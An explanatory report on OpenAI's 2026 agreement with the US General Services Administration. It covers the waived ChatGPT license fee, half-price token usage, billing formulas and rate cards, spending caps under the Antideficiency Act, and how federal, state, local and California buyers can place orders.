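# OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the US General Services Administration: free ChatGPT licenses, half-price usage and cyber defense access for governments

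## What was announced, and the $1 deal it replaced

On September 10, 2026, OpenAI and the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for the whole federal government, announced an agreement on what American governments pay to use OpenAI's ChatGPT. The agreement runs from October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028 and is open to federal agencies and to state, local and tribal governments.

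OpenAI's post *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) sets out a three-part offer. OpenAI cuts its license fee, normally a fixed $15 per user per month, to $0. It takes 50% off the usage charge, which covers the AI processing that a government's staff consume. It also widens access to Daybreak, its cyber defense program, for government bodies it has verified.

The "free access" that OpenAI advertises covers only the ChatGPT license. Governments still pay for what their employees use, at half the normal rate. The 2026 agreement replaced a 2025 offer under which a federal agency paid $1 in total for about a year of ChatGPT.

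### GSA, OneGov and the Multiple Award Schedule

Federal agencies can sign their own software contracts, but GSA settles prices and terms in advance so that each agency does not have to negotiate from scratch. GSA says it oversees more than $126 billion in products and services through federal contracts.

GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule* page describes the schedule, the agency's standing catalog, as a long-term governmentwide contract through which commercial companies sell to the government. A company agrees on prices and terms with GSA once, and agencies can then place orders under them. Agencies don't have to buy anything in the catalog. GSA added ChatGPT to the schedule on August 5, 2025, along with two rivals, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

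OneGov is a newer program that builds on the catalog. When GSA launched it in April 2025, agencies were mostly buying software through resellers, and GSA wanted to deal directly with software makers. GSA's stated reason is that different agencies often pay different rates for the same product. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates one discounted price with a supplier for all federal agencies, and most orders still go through the Multiple Award Schedule. In late August 2026, GSA's *OneGov IT* page listed 23 such discounts, on products ranging from digital signatures to firewalls.

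### Paying by the token

Software companies have long sold office programs by the seat, meaning the customer pays a fixed sum for each person with an account, however much that person uses it. OpenAI's normal $15 monthly fee is a per-seat charge.

Under usage-based pricing, which GSA calls "consumption-based" pricing, the customer pays for the number of tokens the model reads and writes. A token is a piece of text, often only part of a word. Summarizing a 200-page report takes far more tokens than giving a short answer to a one-line question, because the model has to read the report.

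An agency with a thousand idle accounts therefore pays nothing for them under the 2026 agreement, while a small team that feeds in long documents all day may run up a large bill. GSA's *Buy SI* page, which lists AI products for government buyers, warns that usage costs "can grow quickly without proper monitoring" and recommends usage limits. (The "SI" is for "super intelligence", the term GSA now uses on the page where it used to write AI.)

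### The 2025 offer

GSA and OpenAI announced their first OneGov deal on August 6, 2025, the day after ChatGPT entered the catalog. It covered ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organizations, which has administrative controls. OpenAI does not train its models on Enterprise customers' data by default. GSA promised each participating federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, plus 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) gave the same terms and added that the 60 days would include features such as Deep Research, which carries out longer research tasks. The deal also included introductory training.

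The $1 price covered a whole agency. In the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, a GSA spokesperson said the catalog price had been $191 per user per year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Under the $1 deal it would pay $1, as would an agency with 5,000 users. In late August 2026, GSA's page still listed the offer at "$1 per Agency". The same page listed Anthropic's Claude at $1 per user.

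The detailed terms were less generous than the headline. A purchase guide from Carahsoft, a company that resells technology to governments, listed the contract period as August 14, 2025 to September 30, 2026. Every subscription ended on that last day, so an agency that joined in the spring of 2026 got about half a year. "Unlimited" use of advanced models meant 100 million "advanced model units" in the first 60 days. Carahsoft also sold extra packs of these units, sized to an agency's usage. However, under the guide's terms, agencies would not face a "true-up", the later charge software buyers often face for adding more users than they contracted for. Subscriptions also did not renew automatically, so no agency would move from $1 to a full commercial price without placing a new order.

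The 2025 offer already charged for some usage through those add-on packs. An agency whose staff stayed within what the $1 covered will almost certainly pay more under the 2026 agreement, starting in October, because even at half price, usage charges will come to more than its share of the $1. An agency that bought many packs could pay more or less than before, depending on what the packs cost.

GSA published two end dates for the offer. A GSA page last updated on February 27, 2026, listed the price as available until August 2026, a year after the announcement. By late August, GSA's OneGov page listed September 30, 2026. GSA may have extended the offer by a month, or it may have updated its page to match the contract, since Carahsoft's guide also gives September 30.

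The descriptions of who could buy also differed slightly. OpenAI and GSA's February page both limited the deal to the federal executive branch. Carahsoft's guide listed as eligible any department, agency or "other body" of the federal government, which is broad enough to include Congress and the courts. None of the descriptions included states, cities or tribes.

It is hard to tell how many people the offer reached, because GSA's figures combine it with other suppliers' deals. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people. It also reports that an OpenAI spokesperson put the company's users at more than 1 million across federal, state and local governments. OpenAI was more cautious in its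 September post, saying that more than a million government employees "have access" to ChatGPT, which could include people who have never opened it.

### GSA's reason for the change

Laura Stanton, acting commissioner of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, which runs these contracts, presented the $1 price as a trial. She said in the agency's release that GSA had made the early AI deals because "agencies wanted the ability to try new technologies before committing to a ..." Now that agencies were bringing AI into their regular work, she said, "providing consumption-based access is the next logical step."

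In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that he did not expect renewals to cost $1. He expected suppliers to propose prices based on actual usage during the promotional period and to disclose their computing costs. Smeltzer said at a conference on August 13, 2026 that prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026).

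Stanton's account explains why a nominal price would end, but not why the discount is 50% or what price it applies to. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that goes through GSA's release and its OneGov page, found neither a price per token nor the list price on which the discount is based. Barbaccia's forecast was right about usage-based pricing but not about open accounting, at least in public.

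| | 2025 offer | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Price basis | $1 per agency, covering all its users; extra units for advanced models sold separately | No license fee; usage at 50% off |
| Buyers | Federal agencies | Federal, state, local and tribal governments |
| Length | About a year, ending September 30, 2026 | 27 months, October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028 |
| Cyber access | None announced | Daybreak, for verified government bodies (announced by OpenAI only) |

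### Where the two announcements differ

GSA and OpenAI each published an account on September 10. Both describe a 27-month agreement starting October 1, with half off usage, no minimum commitment, training for buyers, and eligibility for every level of government. Each account also includes details that the other omits.

According to GSA, governments can buy directly, through resellers or through supported cloud marketplaces, and agencies can use the Multiple Award Schedule. The discount also covers ChatGPT models in environments authorized under FedRAMP, the federal program that decides whether a cloud service is secure enough for government data. All three branches of the federal government are eligible. GSA also says the agreement incorporates GSA's own AI contract terms.

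Only OpenAI gives the normal price of the waived fee, $15. GSA announced "no platform-access fee" in its release but gave no amount. OpenAI is also the only source for the size of its target market, a public-sector workforce of about 23 million people. It also promises usage estimates and spending controls, which could reduce the risk of unexpectedly large bills.

The two announcements differ in how much they emphasize state, local and tribal governments. GSA addressed its announcement to federal agencies and mentioned these governments further down, among those eligible. OpenAI named them in its title and wrote that it was "extending the same offer" to them, as if this were a separate step. By November 25, 2026, GSA was listing the discount for all federal, state, local, territorial and tribal buyers. This confirms that GSA considers them eligible, and it adds the territories, which neither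 announcement had named.

GSA's release and OpenAI's post differ most on cyber defense. GSA's release does not mention Daybreak. The closest it comes is a quotation from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who says that AI tools can help governments "strengthen cybersecurity". Cyber access is one of the main points of OpenAI's post. Every verified government body will get Daybreak Blue, a tier in which OpenAI's general models refuse fewer defensive security requests, at half the commercial price. They can also apply for Daybreak Red, the more restricted tier, at full price.

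OpenAI introduces Daybreak Blue access with the words "As part of our new policy". Later in the same post, it lists that access with the license waiver and the usage discount as things it will provide "as part of today's announcement", so readers could easily mistake all three for terms agreed with GSA. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) attributes the half-price usage to GSA's release, and both the $15 waiver and the Daybreak access to OpenAI's.

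Other evidence suggests that the cyber access is a company policy that OpenAI announced on the same day as the agreement, rather than a term of it. A week earlier, OpenAI had started Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a worldwide program that commits $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, and it describes the September 10 announcement as building on that program. Bot Mutiny lists several terms that GSA's OneGov page adds to the release, including a review after one year and a requirement that OpenAI report usage and savings to GSA, but the list does not include cyber access. Bot Mutiny did not read the access agreement that GSA links from the page, so that document could still contain a clause on Daybreak.

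If there is no such clause, the Daybreak access would depend on OpenAI's policy, which the company could presumably revise before December 2028 without asking GSA. By contrast, GSA has endorsed both the usage discount and an end date for it.

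## How the bill is worked out

GSA has not published the full price that OpenAI is halving, so the best guide is the rate cards OpenAI publishes for business customers. They allow a fair estimate of what a government will pay, but OpenAI has left some terms undefined, and one of them could double the cost of certain uses.

### From a question to an invoice

Suppose an employee gives ChatGPT a 200-page report and asks for a one-page summary. OpenAI counts the tokens in the request and the reply and prices them by type. Input tokens are the text the model reads, and output tokens are the text it writes. Cached input is text that the model has processed recently and can reuse, usually for a tenth of the input price or less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card (Enterprise token-based pricing)* gives a price per million tokens for each type and this formula:

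charge = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input price) + (cached input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × cached price) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output price)

GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Reading a 130,000-token report therefore costs 26 cents, and writing a 1,000-token summary costs 1 cent. OpenAI takes half off the 27-cent total, so the agency owes 13.5 cents. A follow-up question costs less if the report is still in the cache, because the model can reread it for 1.3 cents at list price.

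Users can also set a model to reason for longer before it answers. The price per token stays the same, but the model may use more tokens, so the same question can cost different amounts on different settings.

OpenAI bills token-based usage monthly, after the billing period ends, according to its *Invoice dates for ChatGPT and API billing*. GSA negotiated the discount, but each agency pays the bill from its own budget. OpenAI's sales page for the agreement, *A new offer for US government organizations*, describes the program as "agency-funded", with each agency placing and funding its own order.

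### List prices in dollars

In late November 2026, OpenAI's dollar rate card included these prices per million tokens, before any discount:

| Model | Where staff can use it | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Chat (as "GPT-6 Pro"), Work, Codex | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Work, Codex | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Chat, Work, Codex | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
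| GPT-6.1 Terra | Work, Codex | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Work, Codex | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program in which the model works through a software task over many steps with little supervision. ChatGPT Work does the same for other kinds of work. Agencies can also connect their own software to the models through the API, which has its own price list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the model's API price as $10 for input and $50 for output, the same as in ChatGPT.

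GPT-6 Astra costs a hundred times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna, so an agency's choice of model can change its bill far more than the 50% discount does. Administrators can restrict which models staff use.

On top of token charges, OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches and 5 cents per minute of voice conversation. Fast mode, available in Work and Codex, doubles the token price for most current models.

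OpenAI charges 1.1 times the standard rate in FedRAMP environments, the surcharge that matters most to governments. GSA confirms that the discount covers those environments but does not mention a surcharge. If OpenAI applies both, an agency working there pays 55% of the list price, an effective discount of 45%.

### Credits, the other way of paying

OpenAI has a second rate card, priced in credits. An organization buys a pool of credits in its contract, and its staff draw on the pool when they use advanced features. OpenAI charges credits by the token for Work and Codex, and by the message for ordinary chat. A message to GPT-6.2 Sol costs 10 credits and one to GPT-6 Pro costs 50, regardless of length.

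A million input tokens on GPT-6.2 Sol cost 50 credits on one card and $2 on the other, which makes a credit worth about 4 cents. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI warns customers not to assume a general conversion rate. At 4 cents a credit, one message to GPT-6.2 Sol costs 40 cents, whatever its length. Priced by the token, summarizing the long report costs 27 cents, which is not much less, but a short exchange with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out costs 0.7 cents.

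Credits are a better deal for people who use only Instant, the setting for quick answers. OpenAI lists Instant as unlimited for customers on credits, subject to safeguards against abuse, but charges for it by the token on the dollar card, as it does for everything else.

Neither GSA nor OpenAI has published which card applies to orders under the 2026 agreement. The dollar card seems much likelier, because GSA describes the discount as applying to "token-based usage" and the agreement has no minimum commitment, which fits badly with buying a pool of credits in advance. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* describes that pool as a contract-level purchase. But OpenAI's card for credits lists "Gov" customers among those whose workspaces (organizations' own separate areas within ChatGPT) may use credits, so some government customers may still pay that way. A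 buyer would need to ask which card its order uses before estimating its bill.

### Whether the $15 fee includes any usage

OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* explains that on credit-based agreements a standard seat includes "baseline access", and customers buy credits for use beyond it. On token-based agreements, OpenAI charges for usage in dollars, and the customer's contract sets any seat fee. The usage charge and the seat fee appear as separate lines on the invoice.

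If the normal $15 fee belongs to a token-based agreement, it probably covers only the account and its administrative features, with all usage charged extra. OpenAI's announcement suggests this because it lists separate discounts for the fee and for usage, but OpenAI has not explicitly confirmed it.

### What "eligible first-party usage" may leave out

GSA says the discount covers token-based usage "across ChatGPT models". OpenAI's sales page limits it to "eligible first-party usage" without defining the phrase. *OpenAI OneGov 2.0* (2026), OpenAI Academy's notice for a webinar on the agreement, lists ChatGPT, Codex and the API as the products on offer, but also limits the half-price discount to "eligible" usage costs.

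"First-party" usually means a company's own service, so the most likely exclusion is the use of OpenAI's models through other companies' clouds. CloudPrice's *GPT-6 Astra*, a price comparison page, lists the model on Amazon Bedrock at $10 to $11 per million input tokens and $50 to $55 per million output tokens, and also lists it on Microsoft's Azure. If the discount does not cover those services, an agency that runs GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock pays at least twice what it would pay OpenAI directly.

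GSA says that governments can obtain the offer through "supported cloud marketplaces". This need not contradict OpenAI's wording, because an agency can buy a service through Amazon's or Microsoft's online store while OpenAI runs it. But an agency could easily confuse this with buying a service that the cloud supplier runs, and then find that its usage does not qualify.

The discount probably also excludes products from OpenAI's partners. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* help page describes a marketplace where large customers can put part of their spending commitment toward such products. An agency without a commitment may have nothing to use there. It is less clear whether the discount covers fees for web searches and voice minutes. They are for OpenAI's own services, which suggests that they qualify, but OpenAI does not count them in tokens, and GSA mentions only token-based usage in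 its description. OpenAI has explicitly excluded Daybreak Red, which stays at the standard price.

### The formula and a worked example

Let u be the list price, in dollars, of what an average user consumes in a month, and assume that the $15 fee includes no usage. The normal bill is then 15 + u per user. Under the 2026 agreement it is 0.5u. The saving, as a share of the normal bill, is

(15 + 0.5u) ÷ (15 + u)

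For an agency with 1,000 users, the monthly figures are:

| List-price usage per user (u) | Normal bill | Bill under the 2026 agreement | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $17,000 | $1,000 | 94% |
| $20 | $35,000 | $10,000 | 71% |
| $200 | $215,000 | $100,000 | 53% |

At the prices above, $2 buys about 285 short exchanges with GPT-6.2 Sol, and $20 buys about 74 summaries of a 200-page report, or three to four per working day for a month. OpenAI says Codex costs roughly $100 to $200 per developer per month on average, so $200 of monthly usage is realistic for programmers.

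The percentage saved is highest for light users because most of their normal bill is the $15 fee, which the agreement waives. As usage grows, the fee becomes a smaller share of the bill and the saving falls toward 50%. The free license is therefore worth most to an agency that gives everyone an account and expects little use from each.

If the $15 fee does include some usage, the savings shrink. For a user who consumes $20 of usage, all within the allowance, the normal bill would be $15 and the new one $10, a saving of 33% instead of 71%. An agency could pay more than the normal price only if the fee included more than $30 of usage per user.

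Growth in usage can also cancel the savings. An agency that doubles its usage at half price pays as much for usage as it would have paid for the original amount at full price, but it still avoids the license fee. Its total bill reaches what it would normally have paid at its old level of usage when usage per user, measured in dollars at full price, rises from u to 2u + 30. A user who starts at $20 would have to reach $70, three and a half times as much, while one who starts at $200 would have to reach $430, a little more than double.

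The bill also depends on list prices, which OpenAI changes often. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 per million input tokens, while the newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2. But OpenAI has announced that the price of Ultrafast, its quickest mode, will rise from three to six times the standard rate for GPT-6.2 models on March 1, 2027, five months into the agreement. GSA promises "stable, discounted pricing", but the terms it has published fix only the percentage discount, not the list price. Bot Mutiny reports that GSA's OneGov page also lists most-favored pricing protections, which may offer some defense against increases.

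### Compared with what agencies paid before

These savings are relative to OpenAI's normal commercial price, which agencies on the 2025 offer were not paying. If 1,000 light users each use $2 worth of ChatGPT a month at the normal price, an agency that was paying $1 a year now pays $1,000 a month, even with the half-price discount.

It is more useful to compare the bill with the subscription that agencies could buy before the 2025 offer. GSA told the Washington Examiner that it cost $191 a year, which is about $16 per user per month. At half price, $16 buys about $32 of usage at list prices. An agency will therefore pay less than it did under the old subscription if its staff average less than $32 of usage a month, and more if they average above that. However, the old subscription came with its own limits and older models.

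### Why usage is hard to forecast

Predicting how many tokens employees will use is much harder for an agency than counting the employees, especially once they start handing tasks to AI agents. An agent rereads files, calls other tools, checks its work and tries again, and each step uses tokens.

*Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) summarizes an October report in which McKinsey estimates that agents use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as a basic chatbot query, and that the cost of a given level of AI capability has been falling about tenfold a year. Total bills are still rising because use is growing faster than unit costs are falling. McKinsey advises agencies to budget at unsubsidized prices and set hard spending limits.

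OpenAI's figures suggest that McKinsey's range may be low for programming. OpenAI estimates that a typical Codex task on GPT-6.2 Sol takes 2 to 15 credits, or about 8 to 60 cents at 4 cents a credit. That is roughly 11 to 86 times the cost of the short chat exchange above. The ratio depends heavily on the length of the exchange, and many Codex tasks cost less than the summary of the long report.

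Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports the research firm Gartner's complaint that usage-based pricing makes costs hard to predict because suppliers are not open about how they count and bill tokens. The complaint is only partly fair to OpenAI, which publishes its prices and its formula. But a customer cannot know how many tokens a task will need, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot determine the exact cost of some tasks until they finish.

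Gartner has gone further and predicted that AI coding costs will surpass the average developer's salary by 2028, according to the headline of a June 2026 press release that Wilkinson links to. To reach a salary of even $5,000 a month, spending would have to grow 25 to 50 times from OpenAI's average of $100 to $200 a month. Gartner and McKinsey both sell advice to organizations worried about technology costs, so they have some interest in the worry, but rising costs are consistent with how agents work.

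Averages also hide large differences between users. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, another research and advisory firm, wrote in August that "a small group of power users can drive a disproportionate share of costs". In a hypothetical agency, 950 people each use $2 a month at list price and 50 programmers each use $200. The programmers are 5% of the users and account for 84% of the monthly bill, which is $5,950 after the discount. If 50 of the other users take up coding agents and use as much as the programmers, the bill rises to $10,900 without any new accounts.

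### The legal limit on federal spending

A federal agency that gets an unexpectedly large bill may be breaking the law, because the Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated or to commit the government to doing so. Agencies must report violations to the president and Congress. The officials responsible can be disciplined, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime.

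A fixed subscription fits this rule well, because the agency knows the full cost when it signs. Under usage-based pricing, the agency owes more each time an employee uses the product. OpenAI sends its invoice after the month ends, so the agency already owes the money by the time its finance office sees the overspending. The agreement's length adds a complication, because it covers two full federal budget years and the first three months of another, but Congress funds most agencies' running costs one year at a time.

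An agency can write a maximum amount into its order, but this protects the agency only if usage stops when spending reaches the maximum. The agency depends on OpenAI's software to stop it.

### What the spending controls do

OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes two main controls in ChatGPT Enterprise for customers who pay in dollars. One is a monthly budget for the whole workspace. When spending reaches it, OpenAI can pause the features it charges for until the budget resets or someone with authority raises it. The other is a monthly limit for each person. Administrators can set a default limit, different limits for groups, and exceptions for individuals.

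User limits and the workspace budget work independently. An agency could allow each of its 1,000 users $20 a month and still cap the workspace at $10,000, expecting that most people will use less than their limit. Managers may get permission to raise limits within their own groups, but this does not raise the workspace budget, so a finance office can control the total while others adjust the individual limits.

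Until someone sets a budget, the workspace has no overall cap and charges can continue to build up. This also applies to agencies that used credits before, because their old limit on extra credits does not turn into a dollar budget when they switch. Spending alerts notify administrators but do not stop spending.

A task that starts just under a user's limit may finish slightly over it. The Antideficiency Act has no exception for small amounts, so a careful agency would set its budget somewhat below the money it has. A bigger gap is that the workspace budget does not cover API spending, which OpenAI manages separately. An agency that builds ChatGPT's models into its own software, where a program can send requests all night, has to set up and watch a second set of limits.

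As part of the 2026 agreement, OpenAI also promises usage estimates and guidance on "FinOps", the practice of tracking and controlling cloud costs. An estimate can help an agency decide how much money to set aside, but it does not limit what the agency owes. Its quality will depend on the data used to make it. OpenAI's *New usage analytics and updated spend controls for enterprises* (2026) describes new tools that break down credit use by person, product and model and identify the heaviest users. Agencies that had ChatGPT Enterprise over the summer may have a few months of these records. A city government buying for the first time has none, so it would do better to begin with a small group and a low budget.

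If an agency with a hard cap relies on ChatGPT to process applications or answer the public, and its staff use up the budget by the 20th of the month, that work slows or stops until the budget resets or the agency finds more money.

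## Who can buy, and how an order is placed

The 2026 agreement sets a price for every level of American government, but employees get ChatGPT accounts under it only if their employer places and funds an order. About one million government employees already have access, or about 4% of the 23 million OpenAI counts as eligible.

Most of the 23 million eligible people work outside the federal government. In September, GSA said its OneGov AI deals across all suppliers had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. If that is close to the size of the federal workforce, 19 to 20 million of the eligible people work for states, local governments and tribes. OpenAI does not explain whom it counted, but the total probably includes employees of public schools and universities, which are among the largest government employers.

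### Schools, universities and contractors

Neither announcement mentions schools, but GSA's general definition of a state or local buyer includes them. *GSA Schedules for State & Local Government*, a guide from the consultancy Federal Schedules, reproduces the list of these buyers from GSA's acquisition manual. The list includes school districts, colleges and public authorities, as well as states, counties, cities and tribal governments. A school district can therefore probably buy ChatGPT for its staff.

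It is less clear whether a university could also give free licenses to its students. OpenAI describes the offer as one for "public servants", and it sells universities a separate product, ChatGPT Edu. Some of the largest public universities already have their own contracts. The University of California's *OpenAI* (2024) page announces a systemwide agreement for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. LAist reports that California State University has renewed its contract for three years, at $13 million a year for 675,000 users.

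California State pays about $1.60 per user per month. At the 2026 agreement's half price, that would buy $3.20 of usage at list prices. The university would therefore save money under the agreement only if its users averaged less than $3.20 of usage a month at list prices and OpenAI included students.

Government contractors are not eligible on their own, but an agency may be able to let them order. According to a May 2026 version of GSA's OneGov FAQ, an agency can authorize a contractor in writing to order through a OneGov agreement when this supports work on a government contract. The FAQ cites Part 51 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for purchases by executive agencies. The law firm Schwabe's *FAR Council Issues Multi-Part Revisions* reports that the council maintaining the FAR deleted Part 51 in its rewrite and moved the content elsewhere, so the permission seems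 to survive under another number. GSA wrote its answer before the 2026 agreement, and OpenAI offers the new terms to "government organizations", so a contractor would need to confirm that its usage qualifies for the discount.

### How a federal agency places an order

Under the 2025 offer, agencies could buy only on a GSA schedule contract, using a special product code, according to Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*. Under the 2026 agreement, agencies can still use resellers and the Multiple Award Schedule, and can also buy directly or through a supported cloud marketplace.

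These options overlap because the schedule is a contract and the others are sellers, so an agency can buy from a reseller under the reseller's schedule contract. GSA has not said publicly whether a direct or marketplace purchase also falls under the schedule. An agency should check before ordering, because a purchase outside the schedule may need a separate procurement under different rules.

The first step is to get the terms from GSA's discount sheet, which has the latest details of each OneGov agreement and instructions for claiming it. Only authenticated government users can open the sheet. It may include the token prices missing from GSA's public pages.

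Next, the agency has to estimate the order's value. The estimate affects how much paperwork the order needs, because federal purchasing rules get stricter as the value rises.

The agency must then obtain quotes, document that it gave suppliers a fair opportunity, and follow its own approval policies. GSA's FAQ states that OneGov purchases "are not exempt" from the ordering rules in FAR subpart 8.4. For schedule purchases in general, GSA points buyers to GSA Advantage!, its online store, and to eBuy, where they can post requests for quotes.

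Under the long-standing version of the rules, an agency could place a very small order with any schedule supplier. For larger orders, it generally had to consider at least three suppliers, and it had to justify in writing any request for a particular brand. These requirements are awkward for buying ChatGPT because only OpenAI makes it. An agency could ask several resellers for ChatGPT quotes, but because GSA has already negotiated the discount, they could compete mainly on support and their own margins. Alternatively, the agency could describe what it needs, such as an AI assistant for 2,000 caseworkers, and let sellers of Claude and Gemini bid too. That would let it compare different products, but it might not end up with ChatGPT.

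The Coalition for Government Procurement's *A Revolutionary Overhaul of the FSS Ordering Procedures* (August 2025) reported that the FAR Council had removed the schedule ordering procedures from subpart 8.4. They are now in subpart 538.71 of GSA's acquisition regulation. GSA's *RFO Industry Webinar Part 2* (2025), a slide deck for suppliers, describes the relocated procedures as streamlined and notes that the new Part 8 instructs agencies to follow them.

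Agencies have been adopting the rewritten parts of the FAR through "class deviations", which are standing permissions to depart from the existing regulation, according to Tutino's *MAS Ordering Procedures Under the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). The formal rulemaking was still under way as of April 2026 (George Mason University, *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2026). In May 2026, GSA's FAQ still cited FAR 8.4. Agencies must still follow the ordering procedures, as the FAQ states, but a contracting officer should take the exact steps and thresholds from the newer text.

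GSA describes OneGov prices as a starting point and says agencies can still negotiate on individual orders, so an agency can ask for a discount larger than 50%. A department planning to spend millions has some reason to ask, although nothing GSA or OpenAI has published suggests that OpenAI would agree.

Finally, the agency issues a funded order. For a small trial, it may be able to pay with a government purchase card, which GSA says will remain available for low-value purchases under OneGov. This is practical because there is no minimum, provided the office sets a low spending cap in ChatGPT.

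It is also unclear whether the discount covers ChatGPT Gov, which an agency runs itself on Microsoft's Azure, or the OpenAI models in Amazon's GovCloud. OpenAI lists both separately from the OneGov deal on its OpenAI for government page. An agency that wants either can ask for its quote to specify whether the discount applies.

Congress and the federal courts are also eligible. They are outside the executive branch and buy under their own procurement rules, so their steps may differ from these.

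### How a state, city or tribe can use a federal contract

GSA's contracts are mainly for federal agencies, but other governments can use some of them through cooperative purchasing. Congress authorized this program for information technology in section 211 of the E-Government Act of 2002, according to the consultancy Winvale. GSA told state, local and tribal governments in *Cooperative Purchasing*, an archived page from 2016, that they could buy from approved suppliers "at any time, for any reason, using any funds available."

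Through cooperative purchasing, a county that wants ChatGPT for its planning department can find a participating seller on the schedule, ask for a quote and order on the terms GSA negotiated. It doesn't need a federal agency to buy on its behalf.

Federal law can make the contract available to the county, but state and local law determines whether the county may use it. GSA warned these buyers in 2012 that they must also follow the ordering procedures in their own acquisition regulations and meet their own competition requirements. Some governments can rely on a competition another government has already held. Others may have to advertise the purchase or collect bids themselves, in which case the federal contract saves them much less work.

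Contract terms can be a bigger obstacle. GSA's guidance allowed state and local buyers to add terms that their laws require, provided those terms did not conflict with the schedule contract. If a state's law requires something that the schedule contract rules out, for example on liability or public records, the state cannot add it to the order and needs a separate contract.

Under OpenAI's offer, a state can ask for the OneGov price in a contract written under state law, and so get the federal discount without using the federal contract. California appears to have done this.

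### California's agreement

OpenAI announced a statewide agreement covering California's state and local agencies on December 4, 2026, in *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants*. Agencies pay no monthly fee per user for ChatGPT Enterprise and get 50% off usage. The agreement has no minimum number of users or minimum spend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's post.

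Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* that OpenAI had already offered these terms to every state in September. California agencies therefore don't seem to have gained a better price, but they did gain a simpler way to buy.

That route is a set of contracts called Statewide IT Shared Services, or SITeS. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026), a notice of June 29, introduced them as a way for state and local bodies to buy AI tools directly for low-risk office work. The state had sought suppliers through its own invitation to negotiate, the California Department of Technology's *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools*, which asked companies to propose AI products with discounts agreed in advance. A department that orders under SITeS can presumably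 rely on that process instead of running its own or working out whether state law lets it use GSA's.

OpenAI joined a purchasing route that Anthropic had opened in July with a half-price Claude deal, weeks after California's attorney general sued OpenAI. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants* that California's technology department finalized the OpenAI agreement on December 1 and that it runs through SITeS. The article is on a small technology news site, but the ordering steps OpenAI gives match the SITeS process.

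A buyer starts with California's listing for OpenAI, which has the agreement and purchasing instructions. The buyer then requests a quote and submits Form 20A, the state's order request for technology. According to the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, state bodies send the form through the department's online intake system, and local governments send it to the department's contract administrator. This process document predates the OpenAI deal, so the instructions specific to OpenAI may add to it.

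Departments under the governor must also assess the risk of their planned use before they buy. For a low-risk use, a department keeps the assessment on file for auditors and goes ahead. For a moderate-risk or high-risk use, it must submit the assessment to the technology department and wait for recommendations. High-risk uses also require a consultation. The state only encourages local governments and other state bodies to assess the risks, so a county could buy the same product without the state reviewing how the county will use it.

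The line between low-risk and riskier uses may limit what agencies can do under the agreement. The technology department lists drafting, summarizing, scheduling and translation as examples of office productivity. OpenAI suggests that Californians could get "faster processing of government applications". Using ChatGPT to summarize an application for a caseworker might count as office work, but using it to recommend who receives a benefit probably would not. Faisal also reports that the agreement covers the API, which agencies would use to build ChatGPT's models into their own systems. A contract written for low-risk office tools is poorly suited to some of those projects.

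California departments could already buy OpenAI's models in other ways. In an earlier notice, the California Department of Technology said that a department using Microsoft Azure could add Azure's OpenAI service through its existing cloud contract. That may still be the easiest choice for a department whose data is already there, but the December announcement does not extend the half-price usage to it. In the same notice, the Department of Technology told managers to work with their labor relations staff so that any required union notice or bargaining takes place before employees start using AI tools, a step that still applies when the tools are discounted.

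### Who has bought since October

By December 5, governments had been able to order under the 2026 agreement for about nine weeks. Neither GSA nor OpenAI appears to have published the number of orders, users or dollars spent in that time. In November, OpenAI's government page still listed "over 1 million" public-sector users, about the same as in September, before the new terms took effect. Faisal reports that California and OpenAI have not disclosed the value of their agreement or how many workers will use it.

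OpenAI is known to have announced only one statewide agreement on the 2026 terms, with California. No city or tribe seems to have announced an agreement. Governments may well have placed orders without announcing them, particularly federal agencies whose $1 subscriptions ended on September 30.

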